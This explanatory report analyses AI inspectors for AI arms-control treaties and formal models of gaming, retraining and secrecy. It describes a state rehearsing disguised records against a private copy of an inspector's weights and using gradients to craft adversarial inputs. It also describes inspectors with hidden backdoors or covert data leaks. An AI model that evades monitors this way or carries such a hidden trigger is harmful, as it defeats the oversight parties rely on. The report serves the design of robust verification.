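# How Inspected Parties Adapt to a Known AI Inspector

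## What an AI inspector is and why a published one can be studied

An AI inspector is an AI model that examines a party's data, code or conduct and judges whether the party has broken rules it agreed to. The inspected party can be a state, a company, a person or another AI system. An answer-only inspector outputs only its verdict, such as "violation" or "no violation". Much of the interest in AI inspectors comes from people who work on arms control for AI. States want proof that a rival is keeping an agreement, but they do not want the rival's staff reading their own files. A human inspector would remember what was in the files, but an operator can wipe a model's memory and restrict its output to a single word.

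Neither side will want to accept verdicts from a model it has not been able to examine, but a party that examines the model can also search for violations the model misses. This problem is much older than AI. Students study past exam papers, and firms study the inspector's checklist.

### A training limit between two states

A hypothetical treaty between two rival states, A and B, forbids any AI training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. During training, a developer uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The number of operations roughly indicates how capable the resulting model will be. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk, propose a similar agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale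 of AI training. Verification is a key part of their proposal because the parties do not trust each other.

A training run at the limit is hard to do without leaving records. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, the run takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 50,000 chips for two months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a check called compute accounting. The data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, a verifier tests whether the registry is accurate, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

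In the example, A and B have a model read the registry. The model runs on a sealed machine in B's data center, reads the job logs and the code behind them, and sends A one word. A second copy does the same for B in A's data centers.

Human inspectors could do some of this now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as currently deployable, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The other attraction of an AI inspector is confidentiality. Hendrycks (2025) suggested in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about deterrence between states racing toward artificial superintelligence, that AIs that inspect code and output "single-bit compliance signals" might make states much more likely to agree to transparency.

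*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes a range of what an auditor could be allowed to report. The strictest option is one bit, a bare yes or no, and the loosest is unlimited intermediate results. In between, the auditor may also point to the parts of a declaration that need a closer look. Even yes-or-no verdicts can leak some information if there are enough of them.

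### Why each side wants to look inside first

If A's engineers built the model, B will worry that it is a spying device that encodes stolen details in the timing or order of its verdicts. B will also worry that the model is biased, judging A's doubtful records leniently and B's harshly. If B had built the model, A would want to be sure that it had no hidden function, such as answering "no violation" whenever a job log contains a secret phrase, whatever else is in the log.

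Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that software has an advantage over people here because all parties can inspect code down to the byte and prove it correct for its purpose. That claim is fair for ordinary code but much weaker for a neural network, whose behavior depends on billions of weights that nobody can simply read. Engineers learn what such a model does mainly by running it on many inputs and checking the results. B will want to do this with realistic records but will not send them to a server in A, so it asks for a copy. An inspector counts as published if the inspected party holds its weights or rules and can run it privately, even if the public never sees it.

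### What the inspected party has on its side

A commenter replying to Hendrycks on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, set out what the auditor would be up against:

- The adversary is a nation-state, with a nation-state's money, computers and staff.
- It has complete knowledge of how the auditor was trained and "probably" has its weights, because it could hardly agree to the inspection otherwise.
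- It knows and controls the data that the auditor will inspect.
- It never has to show those data to the other side, provided they pass.

The last of these is easy to underrate. In most inspections, someone can find a mistake later by rereading the file, but here a "no violation" finding closes the file, and A never learns what the model read. B can also prepare several versions of its conduct and paperwork and put forward only one it already knows will pass.

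The commenter concluded that such a scheme needs a real solution to adversarial robustness, the problem of making a model hold up against someone trying to fool it. This argument comes from a forum thread and has no experiment behind it, but the first two advantages are hard to dispute. On the first, Scher and Thiergart likewise assume that attempts to subvert verification will come from well-resourced states, and the second follows from the bargain itself.

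B's control of the data is more open to challenge. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, including network taps, power sensors, interviews and whistleblower programs, and several of these would give A evidence not written by B. Harack adds cryptographic commitments, which fix a record at the moment of computation so that B cannot alter or replace it later. With both in place, B has to design the forbidden run so that its true records look innocent, which takes more resources and involves more people.

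B can still test draft records before submitting one. It copies the model's weights onto its own cluster, which is cut off from outside networks, runs the drafts through the model and notes the verdicts. A does not receive these queries, so it has no log of them. If the model ran only on A's server, A could count, limit and read B's drafts. With a private copy, the official history contains one submission and one "no violation" verdict, just as it would if B were honest.

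If one disguise in a thousand gets past the model and B's attempts are independent of one another, then trying 5,000 in private gives B a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that works. If the model always gives the same verdict on the same input, that disguise will also work in the real inspection. B's engineers can also use the weights to calculate which small changes push the verdict toward "no violation", so they don't have to guess blindly.

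### Errors, honest and engineered

Before signing, A and B test the model on 200 staged violations and 1,000 lawful records. It passes 8 of the violations, so its miss rate, the share of real violations that it lets through, is 4%. It reports 10 of the lawful records, so its false-flag rate, the share of compliant cases that it calls violations, is 1%. If B files 5,000 lawful records a year, that means about 50 false accusations, each of which B must rebut without opening its books. The designers can reduce that number by making the model more lenient, but this will raise the miss rate.

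The 4% also covers only violations that nobody had tuned against this model. After B has had a copy for a year, the violations it submits may pass nearly every time.

The tuned kind is an adversarial example, an input built to make a model misjudge it. B's engineers might split a forbidden run into jobs of odd lengths, leave idle gaps between them and rename the routines until the model classifies the run as ordinary customer traffic.

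A model can also make mistakes when nobody is cheating. One cause is distribution shift, a change in the cases a model meets compared with those it was trained or tested on. If B's companies start spreading their training over dozens of small sites because it is cheaper, a model tested on single-site runs may misread all of them. In practice, such innocent changes are hard to tell from deliberate evasion. Scher and Thiergart expect a ban on large runs to push violators toward highly distributed training, in which batches of, say, 5,000 chips jointly carry out one large run.

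Goodhart's law describes a different failure, in which a measure stops tracking its goal once people optimize for the measure. Here B never exceeds 10²⁶ operations, but it improves its algorithms until a lawful run produces the kind of model the treaty was meant to prevent. The inspector correctly reports no violation, so improving the inspector would not help. Baker and colleagues also separate verifying compliance with a rule from choosing a good rule, and they leave the choice to other work. Verifying that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train does not show whether that limit addresses the danger.

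### Harder to study, harder to accept

An obvious response is to stop B from studying the model so closely. Baker and colleagues describe the choice as security "through transparency or through obscurity". Openness lets all parties stress-test a mechanism and come to trust it, but it also helps a cheat find ways to spoof it, especially when there is too little time to make it fully secure. They tentatively suggest publishing some details and keeping others confidential.

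*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) includes a neater version of this among its best practices: "transparent infrastructure; secret test content". It gives two reasons for keeping the content secret. Some tests contain dangerous knowledge, such as what a model would need to know about biological weapons, and a party that has seen the tests can "teach to the test", obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

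Separating the machinery from the test works well for a fixed program that runs a list of checks. It works badly for an AI inspector, because the weights are both the machinery and, in large part, the test. Letting B examine the weights also gives it the questions, but if B can't examine them, it must again trust a system that someone else built and that it can't see inside.

All of the usual remedies have this problem. A secret update, for example, changes the inspector without showing the inspected parties what changed. B's private copy is then out of date, so a disguise that B rehearsed against it may fail. But the new version could contain the spying function that B searched for in the old one.

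Random inspection leaves the choice of record, date or model to chance. B can still study everything that might come up, but it can no longer prepare for one known event. It does have to trust that the draw is fair and accept checks at times it did not choose.

An ensemble is a group of models whose verdicts are combined into one. A disguise has to fool several models at once, which should be harder if they fail in different ways. But if B holds all the models, it can rehearse against them, and if A withholds one, B has the sealed box again. Ensembles also require vetting more models. If any single flag counts, three models that each wrongly flag 1% of lawful records could together wrongly flag close to 3%.

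### Proposals, and what states have actually agreed

Several recent proposals allow for an automated inspector, though few depend on one. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart included a mutually trusted AI system that would evaluate each side's models, and they noted that this requires favorable developments in AI. In March 2025, Hendrycks described the single-bit signal as worth pursuing once it becomes feasible.

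The fullest comparison, by Baker and colleagues in July 2025, weighs AI auditors against human auditors and hard-coded tests, meaning software with every step of the analysis specified in advance. Hard-coded tests require foresight that is difficult to achieve. Human auditors can adapt their tests as they go, but they remember what they learn. AI agents can adapt without retaining that information. Baker and colleagues still develop their technical schemes for hard-coded tests, cautiously assuming that the other two options may be unavailable. At the time, it was unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough. Agents have quickly become more capable since then, but this does not settle whether they stay reliable when a state is trying to deceive them.

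Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computation, but could after five years of serious effort. The nearest thing to a working example they describe is a demonstration by OpenMined, a nonprofit, with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. It showed that organizations can jointly inspect code and then run it on private data from more than one of them. However, the participants were partners, and the demonstration involved shared code rather than an AI model judging a rival. It also relied on the kind of protected hardware that Harack and colleagues would not trust to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China.

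In September 2025, President Trump promised something closer to an AI inspector when he pledged to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (quoted in Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). Fluegel saw a political opening in the pledge and advised the treaty's members to spend less time on the proposal's details. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the specialist blog The Trench, found little substance in it. A year later the sceptical reading looks better, since Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, reports that the convention still has no independent inspection body.

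*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September on a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and a dialogue in November. The commitments it reports include no inspections. In mid-November, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Two days after that article, Trump spoke against global AI regulation at a summit in Shenzhen, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). No rival states have announced that they use an AI inspector on each other. A secret arrangement is possible, but there is no public evidence of one.

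### Where evidence can come from

Nobody has observed a state trying to game an AI inspector, and a successful attempt might leave little to see, because an answer-only inspector reports "no violation" for both honest conduct and a good disguise. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and each kind resembles the case of A and B only in some respects.

Mathematical models of gaming and of secret or random inspection give exact results that hold to the extent that their assumptions about costs and knowledge hold. In laboratory attacks on fixed models and on ensembles, the attackers have access to the weights, as B does, but they are usually research teams rather than states and usually work with images or text rather than data-center records. Other experiments measure how much an outsider can learn from verdicts alone.

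Spam filters and malware detectors have faced real opponents for decades, but their owners can change them overnight without the spammers' or malware writers' agreement, which A cannot do. Field studies of people and firms under inspection, and histories of official tests that were published or kept secret, show what parties with real money at stake did when they knew what the inspector would look for. They also show how inspection changes the behavior of parties who would not have cheated anyway. Many of the inspectors in these studies and histories were officials or simple formulas, so the findings are better evidence about the inspected party's incentives than about the weaknesses of a neural network.

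Cryptography can help with the remedies by letting B check that a draw was random, or that an undisclosed update has some agreed property, without showing B the model. The proof B receives covers only the property that A and B thought to specify.

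## Mathematical models of gaming a published inspector

Computer scientists have worked out in some detail what happens when people know the rule used to judge them. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects spend money or effort changing their features to get a better verdict. Performative prediction is the study of models whose deployment changes the data they are later applied to. The usual examples come from school admissions, credit scoring and spam, but both theories assume that subjects know the rule, as they do when the inspector is published.

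### A game with one move each

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a finding that students do better at school when their parents own more books. An admissions office could use the number of books at home to predict success, but parents who heard about this could cheaply fill an attic with unread books.

The game has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, a rule that labels every case +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant holds a case x and may change it to another case y before f judges it. The change costs c(x, y), and both players know this cost function. Contestant chooses the y that maximizes its payoff, f(y) − c(x, y), which is the label minus the cost. Since going from −1 to +1 gains 2, Contestant alters a rejected case only if f would accept some version that costs less than 2, and then picks the cheapest such version.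 Jury wants the label f gives the altered case to match the true label of the original.

Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. Jury does best by working out how Contestant would respond to each possible rule, then publishing the rule that is most accurate after that response. Hardt and colleagues wanted rules that would still work once published because they doubted that secrecy would last.

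They solve the game fully for separable costs, where every case has a price and moving from x to y costs the difference in price, or nothing if y is cheaper. For example, a household that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books. Jury's best rule is to accept cases priced above a cut-off, set 2 units higher than the point where acceptance should begin to allow for what Contestant will spend. A fast algorithm can find the cut-off from labeled examples.

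### Moving the flag

The same reasoning applies to an inspector that gives each record a score from 0 to 1. Suppose that records with a true score of 0.5 or more are violations, and that the inspector flags any record whose apparent score reaches a chosen threshold. Each 0.1 reduction in the apparent score through disguise subtracts one unit from the inspected party's payoff. If a clean verdict adds 2 units, no party will lower a score by 0.2 or more.

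With the flag at 0.5, a violation with a true score of 0.6 can drop to 0.49 and pass. So can every violation from 0.5 up to 0.7. Moving the flag to 0.3 catches all of them, because even a violation at exactly 0.5 would have to drop by more than 0.2. But an honest party at 0.45 now has to pay as well, or the inspector will flag it. For 1,000 records spread evenly over the scale, half of them violations, the results are:

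| Flag set at | Violations that escape | Honest records that pay to pass | Honest records flagged | Units honest parties spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 200 | 100 | 200 |

Every verdict is correct at a threshold of 0.3, but accuracy doesn't measure the burden on honest parties, 200 of whose 500 records pass only after the kind of treatment that cheats use. Catching the first 100 escapees adds 50 units to that burden, and catching the other 100 adds 150 more. Lowering the threshold below 0.3 catches no more cheats and starts to flag honest parties for whom getting under it is too burdensome.

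Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, prove that this trade-off is general. They define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that a deserving party would have to incur to get the right verdict. Under the mild assumptions that looking better costs more and looking worse costs nothing, they show that any rule more accurate than the ordinary one, which does not anticipate gaming, also imposes a higher burden. The Stackelberg rule of Hardt and colleagues is the most accurate and, among the rules worth considering, the most burdensome. Milli and colleagues conclude that most institutions should choose a rule between the ordinary one and the Stackelberg one. Their measure includes the cost a deserving party would have to incur even if it gives up, whereas *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts only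 the effort actually spent, as the table does. By Milli and colleagues' measure, the burden at 0.2 would be 450 units.

The 0.2 in this example depends on how much a clean verdict is worth. If it were worth 4 units, parties would be willing to lower a score by nearly 0.4, and the flag would have to be set at 0.1 to catch every violation. That would put 400 of the 500 honest records above the line. The problem could easily be worse, because a state hiding a forbidden training run may value a clean verdict far more than an honest state does. If the verdict is worth 4 units to the cheating party and only 2 to the honest one, a flag at 0.1 catches every violation but also flags 200 of the honest records, or 40%.

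Changing a score can take more resources for one group than for another, and Milli and colleagues show that tightening the rule then always widens the gap in burden between them. The same happens when deserving members of one group start with worse scores. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, they find that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. In the flag example, a small country that needs twice the resources per point can lower its scores by only 0.1. With the flag at 0.3, it cannot get its honest records from 0.4 to 0.5 through, although a richer country could do so with identical records.

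A bank sets the rule for credit scores and borrowers bear the burden, but two states that inspect each other under a treaty choose the flag together and are both subject to it. Each has a reason to object to a flag that is too strict, which should push the agreement toward the middle rows of the table. It also means that they will knowingly accept that some violations go unflagged.

### Disguise and real improvement

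In the models so far, changing a record has never changed the truth about it. Podimata (2025) distinguishes two kinds of feature in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*. Changing a causal feature changes what the rule is meant to assess, as when a student studies more. A change to a proxy feature affects only the score, as when a student switches schools to improve a class rank.

An inspected party can lower its score by renaming the routines in a job log, which changes only a proxy, or by using fewer chips for fewer hours, which changes a cause and is what the treaty was meant to achieve. Since both can lower the score by the same amount, a fall in average scores after an inspector comes into use doesn't show whether conduct has improved. A designer can encourage compliance by giving more weight to features that are hard to change without complying. Milli and colleagues give the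 example of a social network that ranks pages, where the number of likes may predict quality very well but a robust ranking gives it little weight because likes are easy to buy. An inspector designed this way would give less weight to job names and more to electricity use, even if job names were the better predictor in the original tests.

This also changes the meaning of the strict flag. If honest parties between 0.3 and 0.5 respond by actually cutting back, the burden on them is the lawful work they give up. That loss may not harm the treaty's aims, but the parties that bear it will probably still consider it a harm.

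### Retraining the inspector

Designers usually collect new cases, retrain the model and deploy it again, and the parties adapt again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave this loop its standard mathematical form. It replaces the cost function with a distribution map D, where D(θ) is the mix of cases that will turn up once the designer deploys model θ. The map applies whatever the reason for the change. A bank that predicts default and charges a higher interest rate can help to cause the default, and a party that reads an inspector's weights can rewrite its logs.

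A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on case z. The performative risk of θ is its average loss on the cases that θ itself brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), for z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other available model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the cases it has brought about, so retraining on those cases returns the same model. The optimal and stable models can differ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

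In the flag example, suppose that the designer starts at 0.5 and learns the truth about every record after each round. After the first round, 200 disguised violations sit just under 0.5, so the designer lowers the flag a little to catch them. The parties move to just under the new flag, and the designer lowers it again. With each step, fewer violations can get under the flag, and more honest records sit just below it. At 0.4, there are 100 violations and 100 honest records just below the flag. On the current data, lowering it further would catch as many honest records as violations, so the designer stops.

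So 0.4 is stable, and 100 violations still escape. The optimum is 0.3, but the designer cannot identify it from the data. Choosing it would require knowing that honest parties would pay to get under the new flag and that the violators could not afford to. Milli and colleagues prove that in their setting the stable thresholds form a range with the Stackelberg choice at its strict end. They consider this an advantage of the stable thresholds, which burden honest parties less.

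This account also assumes that the designer learns the truth about records that passed. A bank eventually does, because borrowers either repay or default, but the designer of an answer-only inspector may never find out which passes were mistakes. Staged violations could provide some of this information, but only about disguises the test team thought of.

### When the loop settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the parties' reaction is weak enough. Their condition combines three quantities:

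- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the mix of cases shifts for each unit of change in the model. They measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one heap of cases into the other.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when a case changes.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward away from the best model. A high value means that the data pin the best model down firmly.

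If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining can fail to converge.

Whether successive models settle can depend on the strength of the feedback. Suppose each model is a single number equal to 1 + s × the previous model, where s is the strength of the feedback. Starting from 0 with s = 0.5, the models are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. With s = 1.2, they are 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on, growing without limit. A fixed point still exists at −5, but each round increases the model's distance from it by a fifth.

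Convergence can also be very slow. Closing 99% of the initial gap takes 7 rounds when s is 0.5, 44 when s is 0.9 and 459 when s is 0.99. Spam filters can go through 44 rounds quickly, but it would take 44 years if two governments had to approve each new version of an inspector and managed one a year. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the same feedback strength also determines whether a model that has settled can give valid estimates of its own uncertainty.

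Until recently it was unclear whether a better method could find a stable model where plain retraining fails. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, January 2026) showed that in general this is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for that. The problem is already hard slightly above the threshold of 1, and it stays hard even for squared error and a mix of cases that shifts linearly with the model. In strategic classification, it is hard even to find a rule that no change to a single label would improve. These are worst-case results, so a particular inspector could still be easy to stabilize.

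Two later results avoid the difficulty by changing the problem. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, adds a penalty δ that pulls each new model toward zero. In the one-number example, the rule becomes (1 + s × current model) / (1 + δ). With s = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the models now settle at about 3.3. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty makes the models settle however strong the feedback is, provided that part of the outcome, which he calls the stable signal, does not depend on the model. His example is the time people spend watching a video, which depends partly on how prominently the site shows it and partly on how good it is. An inspector has a harder job because parties disguise violations to remove any stable signal. The result would help only if a violation left some trace, such as its power use, that the party could not alter.

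Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, drop the assumption of a gentle reaction and put no limits on how the parties respond. In one of their examples, no single model is stable. In inspection, this could happen if the inspector gave heavy weight to odd job lengths. All cheats would stop using them, the next model would ignore job lengths, and the cheats would go back to them. Retraining would flip the weight between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo show that a designer can still reach stability by drawing at random from the whole series of models, so long as the method that produced them has "no regret", meaning that its average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight.

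The result is impressive, but stability here means only that no fixed model would have done better on the cases that turned up. A stable mixture could still miss many violations. The setup also assumes that people respond to the particular model that judges them. A treaty might instead hide which model was drawn until the records are submitted, and that would be a different game.

### How a score comes apart from its goal

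*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that the law covers. The distinction matters for an inspector because the four kinds call for different repairs.

Regressional Goodhart can occur without bad intent. A score is the truth plus some error, so whoever picks the best score also picks a favorable error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. If the inspector's errors on different drafts of a record are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest-scoring of 20 drafts will score about 0.09 too low on average, and the lowest of 5,000 about 0.18 too low. A party with a private copy of the inspector could therefore lower its score by almost the 0.2 in the flag example without understanding how the inspector works.

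A designer who knows the size of the errors can allow for this, but the allowance depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. When the tail is long, pushing the measure further can damage the goal.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes cases into a region where the relationship between a measure and its target no longer holds. A party does this when it spreads a run over many small sites to get past an inspector trained on single-site runs, and training the inspector on more single-site runs will not fix the problem.

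Causal Goodhart comes from the regulator's own action. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses wind measurements to place windmills, and builds so many that they change the wind. Similarly, if messy logs were a good sign of cheating and a treaty then required everyone to use a standard log format, all logs would be tidy and the inspector could no longer use messiness to detect cheating.

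Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims, and it can work through any of the other three kinds. Examples include disguise and the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India, where people supposedly bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The agent finds a factor that was constant when the regulator chose the measure, and changes it. A state that uses better algorithms to get around a training limit does roughly this, because the treaty's designers treated algorithmic efficiency as fixed.

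Strategic classification covers only one kind of gaming, the adversarial disguise of known features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which reports the best-known measurements of over-optimization, excludes the adversarial variant on the ground that the models of the time were too weak to attempt it.

### From scores to documents

Some of the assumptions behind these theories fit a published inspector better than a bank. Most of this work assumes that subjects know the rule completely and respond to it perfectly. Podimata calls the assumption of full knowledge far from the truth in ordinary life. Milli and colleagues doubt that people respond perfectly, and mention romance novelists who traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's recommendations. They suggest that an institution could tighten its rule gradually as such knowledge spreads. But a state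 with the inspector's weights on its own cluster doesn't have to rely on such tips. It may not find the perfect response, since searching through a neural network is hard, but it will get much closer than the novelists did.

The models are weaker in assuming that the designer knows how hard it is for a party to change each feature. Hardt and colleagues tested how much errors in this knowledge matter, using 7,076 user tips from the Brazilian review site Apontador, half of them spam. They roughly estimated how hard 15 features were for a spammer to change, treating removing a link as hard, for example, and adding words as easy. They then simulated spammers for whom the difficulties were somewhat different. Their classifier still beat a standard one, even when there was only a little gaming. This is encouraging, but the spammers were simulated and could change only those 15 features. A real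 party also has reason to exaggerate how hard it finds these changes, since the designer will set a gentler rule for parties who seem unable to disguise much.

The theory also assumes that each disguised case takes separate effort. Finding a disguise that fools a large model is more like research, which takes a lot of work the first time and almost none to repeat. A party might therefore leave the inspector alone for years and then disguise everything at once. The convergence proof of Perdomo and colleagues fails when behavior jumps like this. Their distribution map also depends only on the current model, so the same model always receives the same mix of cases, even though a party that has learned a trick can keep using it.

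Separable costs make the best rule easy to compute, but *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that they require moving between any two cases to be free in at least one direction. That is reasonable for a single score, since anyone can look worse at no cost, but not for data centers, where splitting one large run into many small jobs slows it down and merging many small jobs into one takes engineering. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method exists unless P = NP. They can handle any cost function by building it from separable pieces, but the computing time grows exponentially with the number of pieces.

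That number might be manageable for 15 features, but a large model that reads job logs, code and emails has no fixed list of features. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill a thousand-word page from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and nobody can write down how hard it would be to turn each page into every other. The party can also change things that no designer considered features, such as the order of files or the wording of a comment.

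For such an inspector, these theories are useful mainly for predicting the direction of effects. They give good reason to expect that a miss rate measured on undisguised violations will be too low, that a stricter flagging threshold will shift some of the burden onto honest parties, and that retraining can settle on an inspector that still misses violations. They cannot tell us how far a violator can feasibly move a score by disguising a record, which the flag example depended on. Nothing guarantees that this distance is small for a neural network. If rewording a log could take its score from 0.9 to 0.1, a violation at 0.5 could fall to 0, and the only threshold low enough to catch it would also flag every honest record.

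## Mathematical models of secrecy and random inspection

If parties game a flag because they know where it is, the designer could stop telling them, but they would then guess. Whether secrecy helps depends on how good their guesses are and on whether the designer planned for those guesses.

### Guessing at a hidden rule

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a firm that builds a rule to withstand gaming and then keeps it secret. Customers estimate the rule from how it treated some other people, such as friends who applied for loans, and change their features to satisfy their estimate. The "price of opacity" is the firm's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate had it published the same rule. When this difference is positive, the firm would make fewer errors by publishing.

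In the flag example from the previous section, where violations start at a true score of 0.5 and parties will lower a score by any amount less than 0.2, a published flag at 0.3 makes no errors. Suppose the designer hides this flag and the parties guess that it is at 0.35. Honest parties with scores from 0.35 to 0.5 lower them to just under 0.35, and those between 0.3 and 0.35 do nothing because they think they are safe. The inspector flags both groups. The guessed and actual flags give different results for only 50 of the 1,000 records, but the inspector wrongly flags 200 honest ones, so the price of opacity is 20 percentage points.

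Ghalme and colleagues show how small mistakes about a secret rule can grow. Parties who adjust their records all end up near the rule's boundary, where a slightly wrong guess does the most damage. The firm would have accepted everyone affected if it had published the rule. Secrecy is certain to increase the firm's error rate when the affected share of the population is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

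In the simulation, secrecy raised the classifier's error rate by about 0.5 when each customer had seen only a few decisions. The increase leveled off at about 0.3 after roughly 100 decisions, even though the customers' estimates of the classifier were nearly perfect by then. On 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper, the increase fell from about 9 percentage points to about 4 as applicants saw more decisions, and was still about 4 when each had seen 4,096. Secrecy disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections.

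All of this assumes what Ghalme and colleagues call an optimistic firm, which keeps the strict rule it built for customers who know the rule. A designer who hides a lenient flag can do much better. If the hidden flag is at 0.5 and the parties guess 0.55, violators settle just under 0.55 and the inspector catches them all. If the same flag were published, it would miss 200 violations. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that the price of opacity can be negative, and that a naive secret rule can sometimes beat the best published one. But the designer needs some luck, because 150 violations get through if the parties guess 0.45 instead.

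A state that holds the inspector's weights does not have to guess until a secret update replaces them. After that, the old version is its best clue to the new one. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies nearly the same situation. Cases arrive one at a time, and the decision-maker learns the truth about each and revises the rule. The parties cannot see the current rule, but they know all the earlier ones and respond to a weighted average of them, with each version counting γ times as much as the one after it.

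Hiding the current rule can then multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In other conditions the multiplier is k, the largest number of true records that parties could disguise as the same record. This is because a party that can see the rule submits its true record when no disguise will work, and the decision-maker learns from it. If the rule is hidden, the party has to guess and may submit a disguise anyway, and the decision-maker cannot tell which of up to k true records it conceals.

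The result covers decision-makers that never randomize and face the worst possible sequence of cases, when some available rule would have made no mistakes. It does not show that a secret update would make an inspector miss ten times as many violations. Secrecy hurts here largely by slowing down learning, which is already hard when an inspector gives only answers.

### The stress-test model

Secrecy also affects what parties choose to do in the first place. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) ask whether a bank regulator should reveal the model it uses to estimate how a bank would fare in a crisis, a long-running dispute at the US Federal Reserve.

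In the model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator has only a noisy estimate. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society benefits only if the asset's crisis value is high enough. A bank with the safe asset always passes. A bank with the risky asset passes if the regulator's estimate reaches a pass mark, which the bank knows. If the bank fails, it must switch to the safe asset and bear a cost c.

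If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank invests whenever the estimate is a pass, even if it knows the asset would do badly in a crisis. This is gaming, although the bank has not falsified anything.

If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to consider its chance p of passing. Investing gains it u if it passes and loses it c if it fails, so it invests only if

p × u − (1 − p) × c ≥ 0, which means p ≥ c / (u + c).

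Better assets are more likely to pass, so this screens out the worst investments. But with u = 1 and c = 4, the bank needs an 80% chance of passing. If the bank knows an asset is sound but thinks the regulator has a 25% chance of misjudging it, the bank stays with the safe asset and society loses a useful investment.

In the 2020 working paper behind the article, Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy is still better than full disclosure if the regulator can adjust the pass mark freely. A lower mark makes every asset more likely to pass, so the regulator can make the test easy enough for banks to hold good assets while the fear of failing still deters them from holding the worst ones.

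Partial disclosure can work better than full secrecy. The regulator promises a green light whenever its estimate is especially high and otherwise stays silent. A bank that gets no green light infers that the estimate is lower and becomes more careful. However, a bank that gets one invests regardless of what it privately knows. This drawback is worth accepting when failure costs the bank little, because full secrecy would then require such a high pass mark that the regulator would reject many good investments. When failure is expensive for the bank, an easy test with no disclosure works best.

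The case for secrecy is weaker when very different banks must meet the same pass mark. A mark low enough to reassure a bank that fears failing also lets a reckless bank take excessive risks, so full disclosure can be the better policy. A treaty that used the same threshold to flag cautious and reckless states would have the same problem.

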